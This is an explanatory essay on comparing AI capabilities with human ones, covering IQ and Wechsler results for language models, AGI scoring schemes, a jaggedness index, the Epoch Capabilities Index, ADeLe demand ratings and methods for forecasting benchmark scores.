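Brock treats Spearman's general factor as the serious reply to this objection. It is weaker than it may seem, because the factor model assumes that the factor is a number that can be multiplied by a loading and added to other numbers. A large factor is evidence that the tests rank people or models in similar ways, but finding one doesn't test whether the thing behind the ranking is a quantity.

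Some writers on AI safety go further and say that AI has no IQ at all, because its abilities didn't arrive in the order they do in people. Programs mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and later models wrote good essays but miscounted the letters in a word. This is a good reason not to infer human abilities from a single AI score. It isn't evidence against a general factor, since models can improve at many things together whatever order those abilities first appeared in.

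### IQ tests

The most literal way to place AI on a human scale is to give it an IQ test. The website Tracking AI uses two sets of puzzles, a public one in the style of Mensa Norway and a private one whose questions are not online. In July 2026, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private set, according to the Chinese technology news report *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (新智元, 2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and several other models scored between 117 and 123.

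IQ tests set the human average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above average and higher than about 99% of people's scores. (On this scale, a little over 2% of people reach 130, not the roughly 1% given in the report.) Models had already scored above 140 on the public puzzles. Those scores may be higher partly because the models had seen the public questions in training, but the two sets of puzzles could also differ in difficulty.

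The result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 solves this kind of puzzle better than nearly everyone. Calling 136 its intelligence also assumes that its puzzle score predicts how well it does on other tests. In people, one short test roughly predicts performance on others because human test scores correlate. Puzzle scores may be a much poorer guide for models. The NeuroCognition results for the image version of Raven's matrices suggest this, though they cover only ten models.

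新智元 similarly argues that a Mensa test can't measure whether a model gets its facts right, uses tools well or is reliable in a real job. The identical scores of several GPT-5.6 versions may also mean that the puzzles are too easy or too few to tell these versions apart.

### The Wechsler scales

A full IQ test covers more than puzzles. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues adapted 11 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale into text and image prompts, gave them to six models from 2024, and had clinical psychologists score the answers using the standard rules. They left out the subtests that involve drawing or handling objects, so there is no score for processing speed. On each index, people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The last column is not in the paper. It is the average of the three indexes, not an official IQ.

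| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 | 112 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 | 116 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 | 101 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 | 112 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 | 113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 | 124 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash averages 101, almost exactly the human mean, but none of its three index scores is close to that mean. It outscored more than 99% of people on working memory and fewer than 1 in 1,000 on perceptual reasoning. An average can describe a typical person quite well because a person's abilities tend to be at similar levels, but this model's abilities are too uneven for its average to describe them.

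The result also depends on how the indexes are weighted. All six models score above 100 when the indexes count equally, but four of them fall below 100 if perceptual reasoning counts for half the total. An earlier study, *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), also found strong verbal and weak perceptual scores.

These models are now obsolete, and the newer ones in the study did not take the Wechsler subtests. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues instead wrote harder tests, called the AIQ Benchmark, because the models already scored at the top of some human scales and at the bottom of others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six Gemini models.

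| AIQ test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| The same kind of puzzle in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing visual patterns | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |

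In Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' results, models still do worst on the visual tests, but the gap between verbal and visual reasoning has narrowed quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points higher on the algebra puzzles in words than on the ones in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both. Scores for finding the missing part of a picture rose from 53% to 80%, mostly in the last two generations, although the paper's summary describes visual-perceptual organization as "largely stagnant". These results count against the paper's conclusion that models reason much better in words than in pictures, and that this may reflect a basic limit of their architecture.

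These figures can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is better or worse than people, because the AIQ tests have no human norms. A score of 80% on visual patterns would be excellent if people averaged 50% and poor if they averaged 95%. The digit tests would be hard to compare even with norms. They use strings of up to 1,600 items, far more than anyone could remember, but a model that can see the whole string needs careful checking more than memory.

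### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult: the AI must have at least as wide a range of cognitive abilities and be at least as good at them. It uses tasks to test ten broad abilities from CHC theory, and each ability counts for 10% of the score. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

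| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so its overall score is at least as high whatever the weights. How close it comes to a well-educated adult depends almost entirely on the weights. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97%. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would score 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices.

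They also warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and be unable to learn anything lasting from its experience. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits badly with adding up the scores. Taken literally, the comparison means that the lowest score sets the limit, so GPT-5 would get zero.

The scale can't show that an AI is smarter than people, because it gives at most ten points for each ability. A system that proved new theorems would score no higher in mathematics than one that could only handle the tasks on the list. GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't mean that it is 57% as smart as an adult. The ten abilities are a sensible set to test, but they come from research on people and may not be separate dimensions in AI.

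In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two scores. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so 57% is a poor estimate of how current models would score.

### Percentiles on ten faculties

Google DeepMind has proposed a more direct way to compare AI with people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would test the system on several private tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result for each faculty would be the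 percentage of people the system outperforms.

This method doesn't add up scores across faculties, so it doesn't need to weight them. Burnell, who also led the 2023 study that found three factors in early language models, and colleagues suggest how to interpret some possible results. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the people sampled on each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone at anything.

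Only about 9% of people would score above the median on all ten faculties if scores followed bell curves and correlated at 0.5 with one another, about the level found among human tests. Such scores behave as if each person drew eleven random numbers, one for each faculty and one extra, and each faculty's score were its own number minus the extra one. A person is then above the median on everything only if the extra number is the smallest of the eleven, which happens one time in eleven. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. An AI that fell short of this standard could still be ahead of most people on most faculties.

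The proposal contains no results for real systems, and good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. The proposal also depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI together with its built-in tools. They acknowledge that its measured intelligence would then depend on the software around it, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator.

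A model's score can depend heavily on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals for themselves. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

### The jaggedness index

Another DeepMind team proposed a number for how uneven an AI's abilities are. In Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, the calculation starts by expressing the system's score on each task in human terms:

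z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 1 means that the system is one human standard deviation above the average person. The team then limits every z to between −3 and 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z-scores across the N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √( Σ(z − z̄)² / N )

The paper works through an example with two Gemini models and two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, out of 15) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles).

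| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average of 1.99 and −1.02 is about 0.49. Each z is about 1.50 away from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the two z values. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the visual puzzles, so its average rose and its jaggedness fell.

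The index measures unevenness, not ability. A system that scores two standard deviations below people on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that scores two standard deviations above. A strong general factor also doesn't imply that models are well-rounded. If the human standard deviation in the example with tasks A and B is 15, each of the three models has z-scores that differ by 4 and a J of 2, even though scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly.

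Limiting z to 3 hides unevenness in very strong systems. A system 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above on another gets a 3 for both, so its J is 0 instead of 4. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a high human percentile. That would give the limit a clearer meaning, but it would still hide unevenness above it.

The benchmarks' maximum scores have a similar effect. A perfect score corresponds to 2.50 on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a system with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47, however uneven it was on harder problems. Some of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 could be because Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score was already within one point of the maximum and had little room to rise.

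J also depends on which people the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as a group of experts. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its J to 2.01 with no change in its abilities.

### Which claims hold up

People are still better than AI at some tasks, even ones done entirely on a computer. Fable 5.2 built Auden's course with great skill but didn't notice that it was dull, which a good teacher would have seen at once. But AI is clearly better than nearly everyone at some kinds of thinking. In the Wechsler results, most 2024 models scored higher than 98% of people on verbal comprehension, and two years later GPT-5.6 outscored about 99% of people on private reasoning puzzles.

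Achiam's claim makes the most sense as a claim about a weighted average. It is very plausible if knowledge, writing, mathematics and programming get most of the weight, because GPT-5 scored close to full marks on the first three in 2025 and models have improved a lot since. It is much less certain if more weight goes to learning from experience or to judgment about what other people will enjoy. A proper test would need a full set of human percentiles for a current model, which neither the Wechsler study nor the two DeepMind papers provide.

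There is no good evidence yet that AI scores higher than people on a common factor, because no one has shown that people and models share one. Claims like Mollick's are easier to check, since they name the tasks, the people for comparison and the exceptions. Mollick's evidence is a handful of projects that one expert judged. But other researchers could test the claim by giving the same work to Fable and a group of professionals, and having judges rate the results without knowing who made them.

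## Forecasting uneven capability profiles

A strong general factor makes some forecasts easy. A model that beats its rivals on most benchmarks will probably beat them on the next one. It is harder to predict the model's actual score or whether it can do a particular job. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One gives each model a single general score, and the other starts from the abilities that a task requires.

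### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that the earliest and latest language models have few tests in common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The equation resembles the Rasch model, but it predicts scores on whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

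score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. Scores rise slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

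Only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores existed. The software adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together until its predictions match those scores as closely as possible. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so ratios between scores are not meaningful, as with IQ. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

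A forecaster predicts a score by extending the trend in the best models' capability to a future date and putting the result into the equation. In the data up to late 2025, that capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The table applies this trend to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 3.

| Date | Capability of the best model | Score if α = 2 | Score if α = 6 |
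|---|---|---|---|
| Start (GPT-5's level) | 2.65 | 33% | 11% |
| One year later | 3.20 | 60% | 77% |
| Two years later | 3.75 | 82% | 99% |

The benchmark that looks harder at the start is almost solved two years later, so a low score today doesn't mean progress will be slow. New benchmarks are especially difficult to forecast because few models have done well on them, which leaves little evidence about where the curve turns upward. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would tend to make its forecasts for them too low.

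### How well the index predicts

The equation explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the team used the same scores to estimate the capabilities.

A stricter check used time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the capability index to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software, did worse than guessing the average, even though many of METR's tasks also involve software. The samples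 were small, but the result suggests that a broad average can predict better than one benchmark on a similar subject.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to affect the ranking much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the index with another built from different benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

The clearest errors in the index's predictions occur where developers have specialized. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These errors follow the pattern that Burnham called "Claudiness". Forecasters can use them because a developer's next model may well have similar strengths.

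### Extending the trend

Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4. They converted it into a time horizon with this equation, which gives the answer in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The forecast time horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The equation reproduces both ends of the interval if a week has 168 hours, but the central figure looks too high. A capability of 4.4 gives about 1,920 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the time horizon by about 45%, so a good forecast of capability can still give a poor forecast of the time horizon.

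The interval also assumes that the trend continues. From the historical data, the team estimated that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Extending the slower trend for three years would have given a forecast about one unit too low, nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The change is uncertain, since the same procedure found accelerations in 38% of simulated data sets that had none.

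An earlier method tied such forecasts to computing power. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced many models' benchmark scores to a few components. Within a model family, they related these components to the logarithm of training compute and used them to predict performance on more complex tasks. According to the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, this method can predict the performance of new models in a known family, but only on benchmarks already in the analysis. The Epoch index doesn't need compute figures.

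### One score or several

In *One Capability or Many?*, which found one dominant factor on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Zhu also tested whether several scores predict better than one. Zhu predicted each of the four economic benchmarks from the other eleven benchmarks, using the 96 configurations with complete scores. Zhu fitted each prediction rule to four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until every configuration had been used for testing.

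The last column gives the errors in points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

| Information used | Variance explained | Typical error, in standard deviations | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% | 0.741 | ±29 points |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.474 | ±19 points |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.433 | ±17 points |

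With no information, the forecast range would be ±39 points. Using the plain average of the other benchmarks cuts that range in half, and using three factors instead of the average narrows it by only another two points on each side. A forecast of 60% would still mean a score anywhere from about 43% to 77%.

This small advantage appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but reversed with two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by their scores. The tree-based methods were less accurate overall. The gain was too uncertain to establish for τ²-Bench, one of the four benchmarks. When Zhu used the first of the three factors alone, it explained only 11% of the variance, perhaps again because of how the software placed the factors.

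This was also an easier task than most real forecasts. The prediction rules were fitted to the hidden benchmark scores of other models from the same period, and the eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks. The result therefore doesn't show how well academic tests alone predict performance on paid work, or how well anyone can predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken.

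A general score can also predict success on single tasks if each task has a difficulty on the same scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts the Epoch index in this way. A task's difficulty is the score at which an agent passes it half the time, and ten points correspond to one unit in the exponent of the equation. An agent should pass a task roughly 73% of the time if its score is ten points above the task's difficulty, and 88% of the time if it is 20 points above. But estimating the difficulty requires running agents on the task first.

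### Forecasting from what a task requires

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, describes a way to predict how models will do on a task before any model has tried it. Their system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A question that tests whether the reader understands a character's false belief might get a 4 for social understanding and a 0 for mathematics.

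Zhou and colleagues wrote the rules for these ratings, and GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The levels are based on how many people can answer a question correctly. At level 2, a group of 100 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who can, so about 3% of people can. At level 3, the group is 1,000 people and the share is about 0.3%.

To measure a model's reasoning ability, the team looks at its success rate on questions at each level of reasoning, leaving out questions that demand more of something else than of reasoning. The success rate falls as the level rises, and the model's ability is the level at which the rate reaches 50%. A model with an ability of 4 therefore solves about half of the questions at level 4.

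The simplest forecast compares a model's abilities with a task's demands on each scale. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

Predicting a model's success rate on a question requires a rule for combining all the question's demands. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree groups the questions a model has already answered by their demands, such as whether they need more than level 3 reasoning. The tree's forecast for a new question is the share of questions with similar demands that the model solved. The forest averages the trees' forecasts, so 60, 70 and 80% would give 70%. It also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess. Each model needs its own forest because the forest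 is trained directly on that model's record instead of using the 18 ability scores.

The team measured how often the forecast is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. In the figures below, 0.5 is chance. The averages cover 15 models and give more weight to the stronger ones.

| Questions being predicted | ADeLe, average | ADeLe, OpenAI o1 | Llama model trained on the question text, average |
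|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

ADeLe's advantage appears mainly on unfamiliar material, where forecasters most need it. But its predictions are also less accurate there, especially for models like o1 that reason at length before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the 0.71 is probably a better guide than the average.

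On benchmarks left out of training, ADeLe's predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about four percentage points on average. That makes ADeLe better at estimating how many questions a model will solve than at predicting which ones. However, the four-point figure comes from pooling all the benchmarks, so forecasts that were too high on one and too low on another could partly cancel out.

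Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o were about 88% accurate on new tasks. This probably refers to the preprint's figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts. The same measure was 0.83 on benchmarks left out of training.

ADeLe's success comes partly from accounting for how easily a model can guess an answer and whether it may have memorized it, but real jobs rarely consist of multiple-choice questions. The battery also has few questions at level 5 or above, so it would need harder ones to find the limits of current models.

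### Workplace profiles

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to jobs. It compares ability to an athlete's best high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two meters is much more useful for predicting whether they will clear a particular bar than knowing that they cleared 85% of jumps at unknown heights.

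The team measured six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including memory, planning and social skills. Rating the demands of every workplace task would have been impractical, so they asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their work. This approach is sensible because employees know their own jobs much better than they know what an unfamiliar AI system can do. Their answers should also stay useful when new models come out.

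A weighted average accounts for how important each ability is to a task, but not for the level the task requires. Suppose a task depends 70% on reasoning and 30% on memory, and a system is at level 5 in reasoning and level 1 in memory. Its weighted average is 3.8, which looks good, but the system will still fail if the task requires level 3 memory. Prunty and colleagues therefore present their scores as a way to choose which uses of AI to try first, not as predicted success rates.

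They also found that different kinds of work depend on much the same core capabilities. If every activity gave those capabilities exactly the same weights, each system would get the same score for every activity, and the scores wouldn't show which jobs suited it best. The scores may therefore be more useful for choosing between systems than between jobs.

### Uneven results in current models

A single model's results can vary widely, as GPT-6 Astra's do. In September 2026, the model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, according to the technology news site QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025.

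GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 to test agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent in the original study scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, also gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

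A lead in general capability could explain why Fable scored nearly double the other two models, even if Anthropic didn't train it specially for freelance work. In the Epoch equation, the difference between 21% and 41.3% is about one unit in the exponent. If the benchmark's slope were 4, a general lead of a quarter of a unit would produce that difference, which is about five months of progress at the earlier trend. The developer's name alone would have been a poor guide to the scores, since Opus 5.5 also comes from Anthropic and did no better than GPT-6 Astra.

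Results can vary as much within one job. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also from November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users, so the average would be a bad forecast for either kind of work.

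Forecasters have also misjudged how fast scores would rise overall. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Experienced forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

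The general factor helps explain why many forecasts can miss in the same direction. If models improve faster than expected, they tend to do so on many benchmarks at once. Suppose someone forecasts ten benchmarks, with a typical error of 10 points on each. If the errors were unrelated, the average of the ten forecasts would typically be off by about 3 points. If the errors correlated at 0.5, it would be off by more than 7. Adding more benchmarks therefore protects much less than it seems to against misjudging the overall trend.

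### Why rates of progress are hard to compare

FrontierMath scores rose much faster than scores on the Remote Labor Index, but this doesn't show that mathematical ability improved faster than the ability to do freelance work, because a percentage point on one benchmark has no fixed relation to a percentage point on another. In the Epoch equation, the exponent is the benchmark's slope multiplied by the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The exponent has to rise by 6.6 for the FrontierMath score to go from 5% to 97.6%, and by 3.3 for the Remote Labor Index score to go from 2.5% to 41.3%. If FrontierMath had twice the slope of the Remote Labor Index, the same gain in ability would produce both results.

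Putting all the scores on one index doesn't solve this problem. The Epoch index uses an S-shaped curve that counts a rise in score from 50 to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88%. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, but progress that looked steady on one scale could seem to speed up or slow down on the other.

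The equation for time horizons shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The last column gives the time horizon the equation predicts from each model's capability.

| Model | Capability | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The step from GPT-4 to o1 was almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 on the capability scale, but less than a third as large in minutes. Both columns rank the models in the same order, but neither is enough to determine which advance was bigger. It's therefore risky to call progress "linear" or "exponential" without naming the scale.

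In *The Price of Intelligence*, for example, Zhu used a capability scale to measure how much cheaper a given level of AI had become. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of leaking into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998). But under two of the three statistical methods, removing them roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising capability. Under the third, the change was smaller and might have been zero.

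ADeLe's levels have a clearer meaning, since about a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the level below. But moving from level 2 to 3 in social understanding isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as moving from 2 to 3 in mathematics. For most decisions, it's better to forecast in units people already use, such as projects finished or hours of work saved.

### Making a forecast

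Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what a leading developer's best model will score a year from now on the invented benchmark with a slope of 2, where the best score today is 33%.

1. **Start with the general trend.** The earlier table gives 60%. The uncertainty in the trend, from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, puts the score between 55 and 65%.
2. **Adjust for the developer's priorities.** Suppose its last three models beat their predictions on similar benchmarks by an average of 6 points. Some of that is probably luck. If single results typically vary by 9 points and real differences between developers by 5, the forecaster should keep 3 / (3 + 9²/5²) of the 6 points, or about 3. That raises the forecast to 63%. News that the developer has bought training data for this kind of work could justify a larger adjustment.
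3. **Look at the task itself.** The forecaster should check whether it needs something the model is known to be bad at, such as reading detailed images, and which harness the model will use. A small trial with a current model can reveal problems that general scores miss, but it gives only a rough success rate. If the model solves 14 of 20 tasks, its true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85%.
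4. **Give a range that reflects past errors.** Zhu's test suggests about ±19 points for a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. Adding the uncertainty in the trend makes it about ±20, or 43 to 83%. If progress nearly doubled in speed again, as it may have done in 2024, the trend alone would give 81%, so the upper end should be higher, perhaps 90%.

The forecaster should then record how often results fall outside these ranges. Over the long run, about one in twenty should. Several misses in the same year may have a single cause, because scores on different benchmarks rise together. If most of the missed forecasts were too low, the forecaster should raise the trend in step 1 before making any adjustments for particular tasks.
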